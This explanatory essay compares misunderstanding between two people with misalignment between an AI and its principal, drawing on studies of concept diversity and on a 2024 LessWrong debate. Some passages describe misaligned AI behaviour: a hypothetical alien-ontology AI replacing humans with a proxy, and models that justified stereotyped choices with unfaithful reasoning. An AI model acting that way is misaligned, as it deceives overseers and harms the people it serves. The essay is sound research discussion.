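# Is misalignment between two people a useful model for misalignment between an AI and its principal?

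## What is being compared, and where does the question come from?

Misalignment between two people arises when one acts on the other's behalf and does something the other never meant, often because they understand a word differently. Suppose a woman lends her flat to a friend and asks him to leave the kitchen clean. He finds a cast-iron pan with a black film on it and scrubs the film off with steel wool. The film was seasoning, oil that she had baked onto the iron over the years so that food would not stick. He spoiled the pan while doing what he thought she had asked, because he took "clean" to mean bare metal, while she meant free of food with the seasoning intact.

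Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, fear a similar failure. An AI system could obey an instruction and still do great harm, because the words correspond to something else inside the system. People have long experience with the human version and have developed remedies for it, so it matters whether that experience applies to AI.

### The terms

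An *agent* is a person or AI system that acts for another person or group, the *principal*. In the pan example, the principal is the pan's owner. A *concept* is what a mind uses to sort things and draw inferences about them. The friend's concept of dirt included both the black film and burnt food, so he inferred that the film should come off. An *internal representation* is the state of a brain, or of a neural network (the large adjustable mathematical function inside a current AI system), that carries a concept. An *ontology* is the full set of concepts a mind uses to describe the world.

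The spoiled pan is a case of *concept mismatch*, in which the principal and agent attach different concepts to the same word, or one of them lacks the concept. In a *value difference*, they understand the situation the same way but rank the outcomes differently. The friend might know what seasoning is, and know that his host counts a seasoned pan as clean, yet still prefer a bare, sterile pan to a non-stick one. In *non-compliance*, he understands the request but doesn't carry it out, perhaps because he would rather go to the beach.

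The pan looks the same after a concept mismatch as after a value difference, so the owner can't tell from the damage alone which one caused it. She might find out by telling him what the film was. If he is horrified, the problem was his concepts, but if he shrugs and says he prefers his pans sterile, it was his values.

Economists who study delegation have mostly worked on conflicts of interest. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* applies their theory to AI systems. In this theory, an agent earns "rents", or gains beyond what the job requires, because its interests diverge from the principal's and the principal cannot fully monitor it. The friend with the steel wool gained nothing, and paying him more or using a camera to check that he cleaned thoroughly would still have left the pan bare.

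*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that shared concepts have to come before shared values. It uses a well-known finding from developmental psychology that a young child who watches someone pour the same amount of liquid into a short wide glass and a tall thin one still believes the tall glass holds more, because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume. If the child and the adult have to divide juice fairly between two such glasses, they will quarrel even if both care about fairness, because each will think the other's division is unfair.

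The border between concepts and values is less clear than the pan example suggests. If two people disagree about whether a division is "fair", it may be impossible to say whether they have different concepts of fairness or rank the same divisions differently. The distinction is clearest for words like "clean" and "volume", but people most want a powerful agent to understand words like "fair", where it is least clear.

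### Two kinds of disagreement

Psychologists have a related distinction with a way of measuring it attached. Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, separate divergence, in which two agents evaluate the same object differently, from misalignment, in which they represent the object differently. Their leading case is Galileo and Pope Urban VIII. Let *S* be the claim that the sun is the centre of the universe. The divergence between the two men is the distance between the probabilities they give it:

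divergence = |P_G(S) − P_U(S)|

If Galileo gives *S* a probability of 0.95 and the Pope gives it 0.05 (illustrative figures), the divergence is 0.90. But it nearly vanishes for a different question, such as whether there will be an eclipse on a certain date. Early sun-centred and earth-centred models gave much the same predictions about where planets would appear in the sky. Someone who tested the two men only on such predictions would conclude they agreed about the solar system.

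The pan example has the same structure. Every other pan in the flat is stainless steel, and the owner and her friend would have agreed about whether each of those was clean. She could have lived beside him for years without finding out that they meant different things by "clean".

Oktar and colleagues imagine two people who both believe that scientific research produces vaccines, but who disagree about making vaccines compulsory because only one of them trusts academic research. They match on the only part of their views that was measured. Another pair have different beliefs about where vaccines come from, with one crediting research and the other corporate profit, but both support the mandate because each trusts the institutions involved. A single verdict therefore can't settle whether two people share a concept. Estimating misalignment requires a pattern across many answers, although one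 answer is enough to estimate divergence.

Divergence and misalignment do not correspond exactly to value difference and concept mismatch. Two people can diverge over a plain matter of fact, with no values at stake, and Oktar and colleagues count moral commitments among the things that a person's representation of vaccine laws may include. Their distinction still helps explain why showing both parties the same evidence, the obvious remedy for a disagreement, can backfire when their representations differ. If one listener thinks a source tends to tell the truth and another thinks it tends to lie, each new statement from the source drives them further apart, even though both are reasoning properly. Astronomers had a version of this problem. The stars look the same size all year round, which fits equally well with the view that the earth sits still in the middle of them and the view that the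 earth moves and the stars are extremely far away.

More generally, agreement in talk is weak evidence of shared concepts because the same words and behavior can fit different concepts. Rane and colleagues retell an extreme case from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean rabbit, but it might also mean an undetached part of a rabbit or a momentary stage in a rabbit's life, and nothing the speaker does will rule these out. People don't worry about this in everyday life because they assume that others divide up the world roughly as they do. A good part of the dispute is about whether they are entitled to assume the same of an AI system.

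### Measuring how far apart two sets of concepts are

Researchers can't observe a concept directly, so they compare the judgements it produces. *Representational similarity* is how closely two minds agree about which things are alike, measured over many pairs of things. To measure it between two people, researchers ask each person to rate the similarity of every pair of objects in a set, then correlate one person's ratings with the other's.

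Seasoning, burnt food and a factory-made non-stick coating can all cover the inside of a pan. Here are invented ratings of how alike each pair is, from 0 (nothing alike) to 10 (the same), by the pan's owner, her friend and her sister.

| Pair | Owner | Friend | Sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasoning and non-stick coating | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Seasoning and burnt food | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Burnt food and non-stick coating | 1 | 1 | 2 |

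A correlation runs from −1 to 1. The correlation between the owner's ratings and her sister's is exactly 1, because each of the sister's ratings is one point higher than the owner's. The correlation between the owner's ratings and her friend's is about −0.27. The owner and her friend agree that burnt food is nothing like a factory coating, but they disagree about which of the two seasoning resembles, and that disagreement led to the damage to the pan. Three pairs are far too few for a real estimate, but *n* objects give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a hundred objects give 4,950.

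The method ignores any difference that leaves the pattern of similarities unchanged. One person might experience red the way another experiences green. Oktar and colleagues point out that this doesn't impair communication as long as both find red closer to purple than to green. In a neural network, each object corresponds to a long list of numbers, and the method compares only the relative distances between those lists. It can therefore compare a person with a machine that has nothing resembling a brain.

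Any score of this kind depends heavily on which objects are tested. If the test had covered plates, forks and steel pans, the owner and her friend would have scored close to 1. A matching pattern of likeness also suggests shared concepts but doesn't prove them, since, as Rane and colleagues warn, a model may have human-like representations without using them in a human-like way.

AI systems add a further difficulty because developers train them to agree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for shaping language models, people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards the kinds of output they rate highly. Oktar and colleagues observe that this reduces divergence. It can also leave the underlying representations unchanged and make them harder to detect, since the model has learned to avoid the answers that would have revealed them. The paper cites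 a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues on models that had learned to denounce racism. The experimenters gave the models ambiguous crime stories and swapped the race and gender of two suspects. The models kept choosing the suspect who fitted the stereotype, and justified the choice with irrelevant details of the story. Those models are several generations old, and a biased association is a smaller difference than an alien concept, but the experiment does establish that what a model has learned to say can differ from what it represents internally.

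### The argument of June 2024

The comparison with human agents came up in an online argument about AI. John Wentworth posts on the discussion site LessWrong as johnswentworth (2024), and on 10 June 2024 he published *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. In it, he tried to find the smallest difference that would account for his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the best-known pessimists about advanced AI. The podcast AXRP, in its episode *15* (2022), had introduced Wentworth as an independent alignment researcher who focuses on formalizing abstraction. He pictured each person's view of the world as a computer program, and used "delta" to mean a place where two otherwise identical programs differ.

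Wentworth guessed that the delta between his views and Yudkowsky's was the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different minds, learning about the same world, arrive at much the same concepts. Wentworth is inclined to believe it and thought Yudkowsky rejected it. He worked out what would follow if the hypothesis failed badly. An advanced AI would then have an alien ontology, and in the extreme case no faithful and robust translation of human concepts into that ontology would exist. An instruction in human words would not correspond to anything in the system. If the system came to care about keeping "humans" around, it would care about its own conception of humans, and would replace the actual ones with something easier to maintain that satisfied the conception. Wentworth thought humanity's prospects in such a world were close to hopeless.

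Several readers doubted that such a capable AI might not share human concepts, since it would have to talk to people and predict them. The reply was a toy model of an AI that represents the whole world as quantum fields. It predicts people superbly, because people are made of quantum fields, but it never uses concepts such as "company" or "consent" in its reasoning. If it were asked to improve a company in a way the owners would accept, each of those terms would have to be translated into an enormous specification of quantum fields. Nobody expects a real AI to work like this, but the model is meant to show that an AI could predict people without thinking in their concepts.

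One reader objected that such a system could work out what a person would call "the company" and use that. The reply was that this works only while there is a person whose reaction the system can predict. Once it acts where nobody is present to accept or refuse, "would the owners accept this?" refers to no actual event, and the system falls back on whatever stand-in it learned during training. A second reader countered that someone could always be present, and that a system trained to predict human writing would get constant practice at inferring human opinions from its physical model of the world. A third reader argued that an AI whose ontology had nothing in common with ours could not read our science either. It would have to rediscover physics by experiment, which would take decades, and people could switch it off in the meantime. An AI that understood human concepts well enough to use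 our textbooks would probably understand them well enough to grasp what we want.

That last objection seems to me the stronger of the two against the extreme version, but it does not rule out a milder version, in which an AI might share the concepts in a physics textbook but not those in an employment contract. Yudkowsky's own position turned out to be closer to the milder version. According to MIRI's *July 2024 newsletter* (2024), he replied that he expects AIs to have abstractions similar to ours for the predictive parts of the natural world, with larger gaps for concepts involving values or a mind's view of itself. He added that he would worry about steering advanced systems reliably even if their abstractions resembled ours.

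The worry about alien minds continued after the thread. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* addresses the version in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that drives that look harmless in familiar conditions lead to catastrophe when the system grows more powerful or meets unfamiliar inputs. The essay grants that the concern has force but finds it less alarming than they do, particularly for AIs of intermediate ability, mainly because people need not build systems that pursue long-term outcomes for their own sake.

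### "Would two random humans have the same problem?"

A commenter under Yudkowsky's reply asked whether the argument also applied to people. The commenter's brain differs from Yudkowsky's, so the two will attach different concepts to "be helpful" or "don't betray Eliezer", and some phrases that mean something to one of them may mean nothing to the other. Suppose Yudkowsky is the principal and the commenter is his agent, who always follows the instructions as he understands them. Is Yudkowsky still doomed if there is a large enough power differential, meaning the gap between what the agent can do and what the principal can check, correct or resist?

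The question is awkward for anyone who argues that AI is dangerous because its ontology is alien to ours. If the answer is yes, then giving great power to any faithful human servant would also be a catastrophe, and the danger from AI is partly the ordinary danger of giving anyone that much power. If the answer is no, then some amount of concept mismatch is survivable, and the pessimist has to explain why the amount between a person and an AI is too much.

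The replies mostly tried to explain why people are a special case. One reader argued that an AI's different architecture could give it different concepts. A person may think about a task in terms of the willpower it needs, while an AI might instead have internal concepts for electricity or computing threads. Human brains share more or less one design, so on this view a serious mismatch between two people requires unusual brains. Examples would be a genius and someone with brain damage, or an ordinary person and someone who does not suffer because of a genetic quirk. The same reader also imagined copying a human mind onto a computer. If the simulation were imperfect and details of the hardware affected the uploaded mind, the concepts that person used to think about their own mind might diverge from everyone else's. Another commenter added that an AI would also perceive and act on the world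 through different sensors and actuators.

A follow-up comment summed this up as a difference of degree. Two people usually differ a little, some people differ a lot, and AIs differ from people in many large ways. How much difference is too much, and what is the case that AI systems exceed that amount, even if they always comply?

Differences in architecture explain less than they appear to, because what two minds have learned can separate them as surely as what they are made of. The child and the adult with the juice have the same kind of brain, though at different stages of growth. So do two physicists whom Rane and colleagues describe, an Aristotelian and a Newtonian. They cannot hold a useful conversation about "motion" because the Aristotelian uses the word to explain changes of quality and the Newtonian uses it to explain the flight of projectiles. The uploaded person, in contrast,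 has a human past but nonhuman hardware. Current language models differ from people in hardware and in much of their experience, but they learn from an immense amount of human writing. It is hard to say in advance which of these will matter most.

Rane and colleagues think that people already have a great deal in common in how they conceive of the world. Your "apple" may be red and sweet and mine green and tart, but we can still do business at a fruit stall because we have similar bodies, senses and customs. They think an AI should meet a higher standard of proof because it doesn't share our bodies or experience.

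### Three ways in which the human case could be a useful model

On one reading, an AI agent poses the same problem as a human agent, and to the same degree. To test this, researchers would collect similarity ratings from many people, score how closely each pair of people agrees, and see how widely those scores vary. They would then score AI systems against the same people. The reading would gain support if the AI systems' scores fell within the human range, including on the words that matter in instructions, and if the systems misread requests about as often as human agents do and over the same words. The scores alone would not be enough, because a system can have a representation without using it.

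Misalignment between an AI and its principal could also be a larger version of misalignment between two people. AI systems would then fall outside the range of human variation, but their failures would follow the same pattern as human ones. Mistakes would cluster on the words that people already disagree about and become more frequent as the measured distance grew, and the remedies that work between people (explaining, giving examples, asking before acting) would reduce them. Unusual pairs of people would be better models than typical pairs. Rane and colleagues give an example that fits this pattern, an image classifier that learned to label snow as "wolf" because the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. No adult would make that mistake, but anyone can understand it once it is pointed out, and more varied photographs would largely correct it. The classifier is far more primitive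 than today's systems, so it illustrates the pattern but provides little evidence about them.

The remaining possibility is that AI presents a different problem, for which human misunderstanding, whether small or large, is the wrong model. Failures that don't depend on how far the system's concepts are from its principal's would be evidence for this. A system might score as close to its principal as a sibling does and explain the instruction correctly when asked, but still do something else. Yudkowsky's separate worry about steering would lead us to expect such failures. It would also be evidence if remedies that work between people failed with AI. For example, an explanation might change what the system says about seasoned pans but not what it does to them.

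The answer may differ from concept to concept. An AI could match people on "electron", differ from them more than they differ from each other on "clean", and have no concept that corresponds to "easy to understand". The size of the mismatch also doesn't determine the size of the harm, which is why the commenter's question included a condition about power. The friend's idea of a clean pan lost his host one pan, but the same idea could have done far more damage if he had been in charge of every kitchen in the country.

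## How different are the concepts of two people who use the same words?

We can better judge whether an AI system's concepts are too far from its principal's if we know how far apart two people's concepts usually are. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this with questions about animals and politicians. They chose common animals because people seemed most likely to share those concepts, and politicians because political beliefs might make people's concepts of them differ.

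The researchers recruited 1,799 people in the United States through an online job marketplace. Half judged ten animals and half judged ten American politicians. Each participant got one target, such as "finch", and saw all 36 possible pairs of the other nine animals or politicians. For each pair, they said which one was more like the target, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Every question appeared twice so that the researchers could tell settled opinions from careless answers. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer.

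People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, so most had settled views, but they often disagreed with each other. Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, note that 55% of participants thought a seal was more like a penguin than a whale. Marti and colleagues found that agreement between different people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across words. This measure can't be a plain count of matching answers, because two people picked at random will match about half the time or more on any question with only two answers. The more useful results come from sorting people into groups.

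### From answers to a number of concepts

About 90 people judged each target. A statistical model grouped people who gave similar answers, and each group counted as one version of the concept. The model uses few groups where it can, since giving each person a separate group would fit the answers perfectly without explaining them, but it doesn't use so few that it predicts the answers badly.

The preference for simplicity has an exact form. Before the model looks at any answers, it gives each possible arrangement of people a weight proportional to

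(x₁ − 1)! × (x₂ − 1)! × … × (x_k − 1)!

where x₁ to x_k are the sizes of the *k* groups. For ten people, one group of ten has a weight of 9!, or 362,880. Two groups of five have a weight of 4! × 4!, or 576, and ten groups of one have a weight of 1. The answers therefore have to differ a good deal before the model will split people up.

It found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. To estimate how many more versions exist outside the sample, the researchers borrowed a method from ecology. A biologist who keeps netting butterflies of species she has seen only once can infer that the forest holds others she hasn't seen at all. The basic formula is

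estimated total = groups found + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

where *n* is the number of people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. If 90 people fell into ten groups, four of them with one member and two with two, the estimate would be about 14. The paper uses a refined version that also takes account of groups of three and four. Its estimates run from about 5 to 50 depending on the word, and it concludes that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty versions.

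That number can be misleading because a version held by one person counts as much as a version held by half the population. The chance that two random people hold the same version is more informative. It ranges from 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians. In Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*, Celeste Kidd, the paper's senior author, put it at around 12% for "penguin", slightly below the paper's range for animals.

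A second experiment produced similar counts with a different method. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and 1,000 others said whether each of 105 adjectives applied. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and don't have feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful. They agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but split over whether he is interesting. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that some of this disagreement could come from the adjectives, since two people might have the same concept of a seal but different concepts of grace.

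### Where one concept ends and another begins

These numbers depend on how large a difference has to be before it counts. Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019), in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, an earlier study from the same laboratory, give the example of two people whose ideas of "blue" centre on slightly different wavelengths, 470 and 480 nanometres. It isn't obvious whether they have two concepts of blue or one. Under this method, people have different concepts when their answers differ by more than ordinary inconsistency would explain.

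The 2023 paper's cutoff for sharing a concept is easiest to see with only two participants. Let *r* be how often a person repeats their own answer. Each question on which the two people match multiplies the odds that they share a concept by 2*r*, and each question on which they differ multiplies the odds by 2(1 − *r*). With *r* at 0.88, those factors are 1.76 and 0.24. If the odds start even, the two people count as sharing a concept when they differ on ten or fewer of the 36 questions, and as having different concepts when they differ on eleven or more.

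If people had answered more consistently, with *r* at 0.95, the limit would have been seven differences, and at 0.75 it would have been thirteen. With 90 people the limit is less sharp, because each person is compared with whole groups, but it shifts for the same reasons. More questions would also reveal more groups, and Marti and colleagues expect questions about more unusual cases to do the same. The count of 12 concepts of "penguin" is therefore the number of groups that one questionnaire could distinguish.

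People in different groups still have a lot in common. The psychologist Susan Gelman, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that "there's something that's shared", and according to the article, nobody confuses penguins with albatrosses.

### Borderline cases and confident disagreement

In a 2019 study, Martí and colleagues looked for disagreement by asking about borderline cases, such as whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child, and whether it is honest to make statements that are true but misleading. They put 200 such questions to 104 people and estimated that each word had about five concepts. The estimate was similar for frequent nouns such as "day" and political words such as "freedom".

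Two people can disagree about a borderline case even when they share the same concept. For example, two people with the same idea of an adult may both be unsure about a 17-year-old and guess differently. *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate this kind of uncertainty from differences in concepts, using cartoon faces. First, 253 people adjusted the faces with a slider, each passing the result to the next person. Some tried to make a face as happy as possible, others as sad as possible, and others as hard to read as possible. Then 684 new people rated 1,028 of the faces for happiness, sadness and four other emotions.

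As expected, when people judged whether a face was positive or negative overall, they disagreed most about the ambiguous faces. But their ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for the faces designed to look happy than for the ambiguous ones. They agreed more about labels that plainly didn't fit. After adjustment for how each person used the slider, the average standard deviation of ratings for the happy faces was 0.59 for "happy" and 0.46 for "sad".

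Disagreement about a clear case is more troublesome for someone delegating a task than disagreement about a borderline one, because an agent who notices that a case is borderline may ask. The friend who scrubbed the seasoning off the pan saw no reason to ask, because he thought the black film was clearly dirt. But the face ratings are only weak evidence that mistakes like his are common. The slider records how happy a face looks, and two people who put it in different places might both say yes if asked whether the face is happy.

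### Why people seldom notice

How much participants expected others to agree with them may matter more for delegation than the number of groups. Marti and colleagues found that people expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. Even people who gave a rare answer tended to think they were in the majority. Guesses rose reliably only when actual agreement was above about 80%. In the 2019 study, most guesses were also above half, and the second most common guess was that everybody would agree.

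A guess of two thirds may show a lack of information more than an inflated opinion of one's own views. Suppose a participant knows nothing about other people's views of penguins except that one person, herself, gave a certain answer. If every level of agreement seemed equally likely to her beforehand, she should guess exactly two thirds. (This is Laplace's rule of succession, under which one success in one trial makes the chance of another 2/3.) But the guess doesn't help her spot which of her answers are unusual, which is what a principal needs to know. The pan's owner would have mentioned the seasoning if it had occurred to her that her friend might not know about it.

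### Do people differ more over abstract words?

People state their values in abstract words such as "fair", "harm" and "honest". If they disagree this much about penguins, they might disagree far more about fairness, as the neuroscientist Kris De Meyer suggested to Scientific American. A plausible reason is that we can correct a child who calls a cow a horse by pointing to a horse, but we can't point to fairness.

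Wang and Bi (2021), in *Idiosyncratic Tower of Babel*, compared how 20 adults understood 90 Chinese nouns, ranging from physical objects to abstractions such as "relationship" and "effect" (listed in Concepticon's *Concept list Wang 2021 90*). They used ratings to measure how each participant related the words in meaning, and recorded the brain activity that each word evoked. On both measures, participants differed more on more abstract words, and the researchers could model the size of the disagreement from how much sensory or language experience goes with a word.

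Twenty people is a small sample, and a much larger one suggests that concreteness has only a slight effect on what people say. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz, 2026) analyzes free associations from volunteers who typed the first three words that came to mind for a given noun. A language-processing program turned each set of three words into a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and Durstewitz measured how tightly people's points clustered for each of 7,619 nouns. Concrete nouns had tighter clusters, but the correlation was only 0.166 after he allowed for words with several dictionary senses. Concreteness therefore accounts for less than 3% of the variation between nouns, so it is a poor guide to whether people mean the same thing by any particular word.

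*Determining the Relativity of Word Meanings Through the Construction of Individualized Models* (Johns, 2024) also found that concreteness explains part of the difference between people. It compared 500 Reddit users, each of whom had written at least 3.8 million words. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (Durstewitz and Buehler, 2026) objects that Reddit users choose which communities to join and adapt their language to them. Someone who writes about "pressure" on a plumbing forum and someone who writes about it on a parenting forum may have the same concept of it.

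The evidence from brain scans is contradictory. In the conference poster *Inter-Subject Neural Reliability Increases with Conceptual Abstractness*, Mazurchuk, Binder and colleagues (2026) found that brain activity was more alike across people for abstract nouns than for concrete ones, the opposite of Wang and Bi's result. They ran three experiments, with 44, 44 and 23 participants, and scanned people while they rated the familiarity of nouns, 806 in total. In the default mode network, a set of linked brain regions, the correlation between a noun's concreteness and the consistency of brain activity across people was −0.65, −0.46 and −0.38 in the three experiments. They argue that abstract words draw on social and emotional experience, so these words need not be more idiosyncratic than words that draw on sight and touch.

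*Neural Representations of Concreteness and Concrete Concepts Are Specific to the Individual* (Botch and Finn, 2024) reports brain scans of people listening to four stories. The brain's response to abstractness varied within individuals as well as between them. Some apparent differences between two people may therefore be variation that each of them shows from one occasion to the next.

People probably do differ somewhat more over abstract words than concrete ones when researchers ask them about meaning, but the difference is too small and too disputed to support the claim that value words pose an especially severe problem. How much people argue about a thing may matter more than whether it is concrete. In the 2023 study, participants varied more over politicians such as Hillary Clinton and Ronald Reagan than over animals, even though particular people are about as concrete as anything can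 be.

### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind are a good test of whether very different experience leads to very different concepts, because they have never seen a colour yet learn the same colour words as everyone else. The review *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports that their conceptual knowledge strongly resembles that of sighted people, even for objects and events that people usually learn about by sight.

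The resemblance extends to the kind of judgement that divided people over penguins. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* describes work by Bedny and colleagues in which blind and sighted adults judged how similar words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" were in meaning. The two groups' judgements were virtually indistinguishable. (Two groups can match while individuals inside each differ, so this doesn't contradict Marti and colleagues.)

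Blind people often have consistent associations with colours too, which they learn through language. According to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*, they agree with sighted people most about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of manufactured things whose colour has a purpose, such as stop signs. They agree less about manufactured things whose colour has no purpose. Someone can explain in words why a stop sign is red.

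Some differences remain between blind and sighted people's concepts. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only the sighted participants thought a bear was bigger than a cow. In another experiment, most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables, but blind participants didn't use colour when they sorted them into groups. Asking only what colour a tomato is would not have revealed this difference.

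Language presumably does much to make the two groups' concepts more alike. *Mind Melds* argues that sharing a language requires at least some agreement in concepts. In its example, people arranging colours by similarity will produce more similar arrangements if they all rely on the same categories, putting the blues together and the reds together.

More ordinary differences in experience seem to have modest effects. Durstewitz tested whether people of different ages had more distant associations for 25 social and economic words, and found a significant relationship for ten, including "education" and "society". Distance from the equator mattered for six of 25 words about climate and ecology, such as "hail". The strongest correlations in either set were only about 0.20.

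### When a difference in concepts matters

Two people who use the same word often have measurably different concepts, and they rarely notice. But this difference doesn't necessarily lead one of them to do something the other didn't want. For example, one zookeeper may think penguins resemble whales and another may think they resemble ostriches, but both can feed them the same fish.

Duan and Lupyan looked directly for consequences of differences between people's concepts. They found that some people judge likeness mainly by what kind of thing something is, while others give more weight to where it is found. The first group would say a train is more like a motorcycle than a platform. People's tendencies with animals partly carried over to manufactured objects, with a correlation of 0.33. They then had people play a guessing game in which one player gave three clues to a word, such as "dark",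 "wings" and "nocturnal" for "bat", and another tried to guess it.

Players whose habits were more alike did slightly better. The estimated effect of a difference in habits was −0.13, with a margin of error from −0.26 to 0, so it was barely distinguishable from zero. The guesser also couldn't ask questions, which can clear up a good deal of confusion in ordinary conversation.

Durstewitz and Buehler asked 125 people to define nine things, including a plant, a jacket and chess, in a sentence or so. The participants also chose which of two descriptions better matched their idea of each thing. For "plant", one choice was between a tall oak in a wild forest and a small orchid in a pot. The researchers then predicted each choice by checking which description was closer in meaning to that person's definition. These predictions were right 63.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% when the researchers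 used somebody else's definition.

The 2.4-point gain from using a person's own definition was statistically reliable, but it would be of little use for predicting what that person would do. The definitions may be part of the reason. People repeated their own choices 89.3% of the time, so something stable guided those choices, but a definition of 100 to 150 characters evidently captured little of it.

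Effects that are small on average can be large in particular cases. Duan and Lupyan describe a 2000 study by Suessbrick and colleagues about a question in a United States government survey, "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?" The answer determined whether the survey asked about smoking in more detail. About half the respondents counted only puffs they inhaled, while the rest counted every puff. Some 23% counted only cigarettes they finished, and 54% counted any cigarette they took a single puff from. Across the 37 concepts the study examined this way, only 51% of respondents held the most common interpretation.

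This would usually make no difference. Under any of these interpretations, someone who has smoked a pack a day for years will say yes, and someone who has never tried a cigarette will say no. The interpretations lead to different answers only for people such as someone who took a few puffs at parties for a decade. A similarity score measures how far apart two concepts are overall, but a principal also needs to know whether the task will involve a case where the concepts differ.

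## How does a difference in concepts turn into unwanted action?

A difference in concepts can lead an agent to do something the principal does not want when he follows her instruction, because he interprets her words using his own concepts. If she gives no instruction and he tries to work out what she wants by watching her, he may misread her because he assumes that she sees the same options as he does.

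### When the agent follows an instruction

Suppose a woman asks her nephew to clear the junk out of her attic, which holds 100 things. Each would call 30 things junk, and 24 of these are the same. Six are junk only to her and six only to him, so they would label 88 of the 100 things the same way. Under the rule Marti and colleagues applied to answers about penguins, two people who matched this often would count as sharing a concept.

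The nephew takes his 30 things to the tip, including six that his aunt wanted. Say that each piece of real junk he removes is worth 1 to her. Five of the mistakes, such as a chipped lamp, cost her 1 each. The sixth is a shoebox of letters from her late husband, and losing it costs her 100. The result of the afternoon is

24 − (5 × 1 + 100) = −81

She would have been better off if he had stayed at home. If the letters had been worth no more than the lamp, the same 88% agreement would have left her 18 ahead. Closer agreement might not have helped much. If the two had agreed on 98 labels, but the letters were the only thing she wanted that he still called junk, the result would have been 29 − 100 = −71.

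High agreement limits how many mistakes the nephew makes, but it limits the total loss only if the harm from each mistake is also limited. If his mistakes fell at random among the 70 things she wanted to keep, the letters would have a 6 in 70 chance of being thrown out, or about 9%. But mistakes caused by mismatched concepts are seldom random. If he takes "junk" to mean old and worn things, and she means things she no longer cares about, everything he wrongly throws out will be old and worn. Keepsakes tend to be old and worn too, so the letters' chance of being thrown out is higher than 9%.

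### When the agent infers what the principal wants

Often nobody spells out an instruction, and the agent has to pick up the principal's preferences from what she does. Engineers have a formal version of this called inverse reinforcement learning. A reward function gives each outcome a number for how much someone wants it. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the behavior that earns the most. The inverse method starts from the behavior and looks for the reward function that would explain it:

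P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) × P(R)

Here ζ is the path the observer saw the person take, and R is a candidate reward function. To work out P(ζ | R), the probability that she would take that path if R were her reward function, the observer has to assume something about how she plans. The observer usually assumes that she plans well, or nearly so, for the world as it really is.

Mark Ho and colleagues argue in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) that a person first forms a simplified picture of a task, called a *construal*, which leaves out most of the details, and then plans within it. A driver overtaking on a motorway needs to think about the car in front and the car in the next lane, but she can ignore a car parked on the verge. In their theory, each extra detail takes effort to include, so it is worth including only if it improves the plan enough to justify that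 effort. The theory correctly predicted which parts of a task people would attend to in several planning experiments.

A construal can also leave out something that matters. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes Alice, who wants a coffee and strongly prefers a small bakery to a fast-food franchise. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that she could reach by cutting through a building, but she doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the franchise. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

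The remedy they propose is to infer the reward and the construal together:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

T̃ is the person's own picture of which actions lead where, while T is how the world really works. Some invented numbers show why the difference matters. Suppose Alice picks her favorite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places, and always goes to the franchise when she thinks she can reach only that. Both observers initially consider the two preferences equally likely. One assumes she knows about the unlocked buildings, while the other gives that a probability of one half. The table shows the probability each then assigns to Alice preferring the bakery, which she does.

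| What the observer has seen | Infers reward only | Infers reward and construal |
|---|---|---|
| Two trips to the franchise, with the bakery behind an unlocked building | 0.3% | 35% |
| The same two trips, plus one to the bakery when it faced an open street | 5% | 91% |

After the first two trips, the observer who allows for a construal still favors the wrong conclusion, but she is unsure enough that one informative trip corrects her. The other observer is so confident that the same trip barely changes his mind.

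Rane and colleagues simulated a version of this in three grid worlds, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and square blocks that stood for buildings. Some blocks had light blue notches that a walker could pass through. The walker preferred either the pink or the yellow goal, and either knew the notches were passable or treated every block as solid. Running these four combinations in each grid gave twelve trajectories.

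The two methods did about equally well when the walker understood notches. They differed on a walker who preferred pink but didn't understand notches, and so reached the pink goal in only one of the three grids. The reward-only method confidently concluded that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred a preference for pink.

The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker knew about the notches and which goal the walker preferred. In the hard case, 70% got the preference right, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Across the four cases, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint method's and at 0.76 with the reward-only method's, but a correlation over four points is weak evidence by itself.

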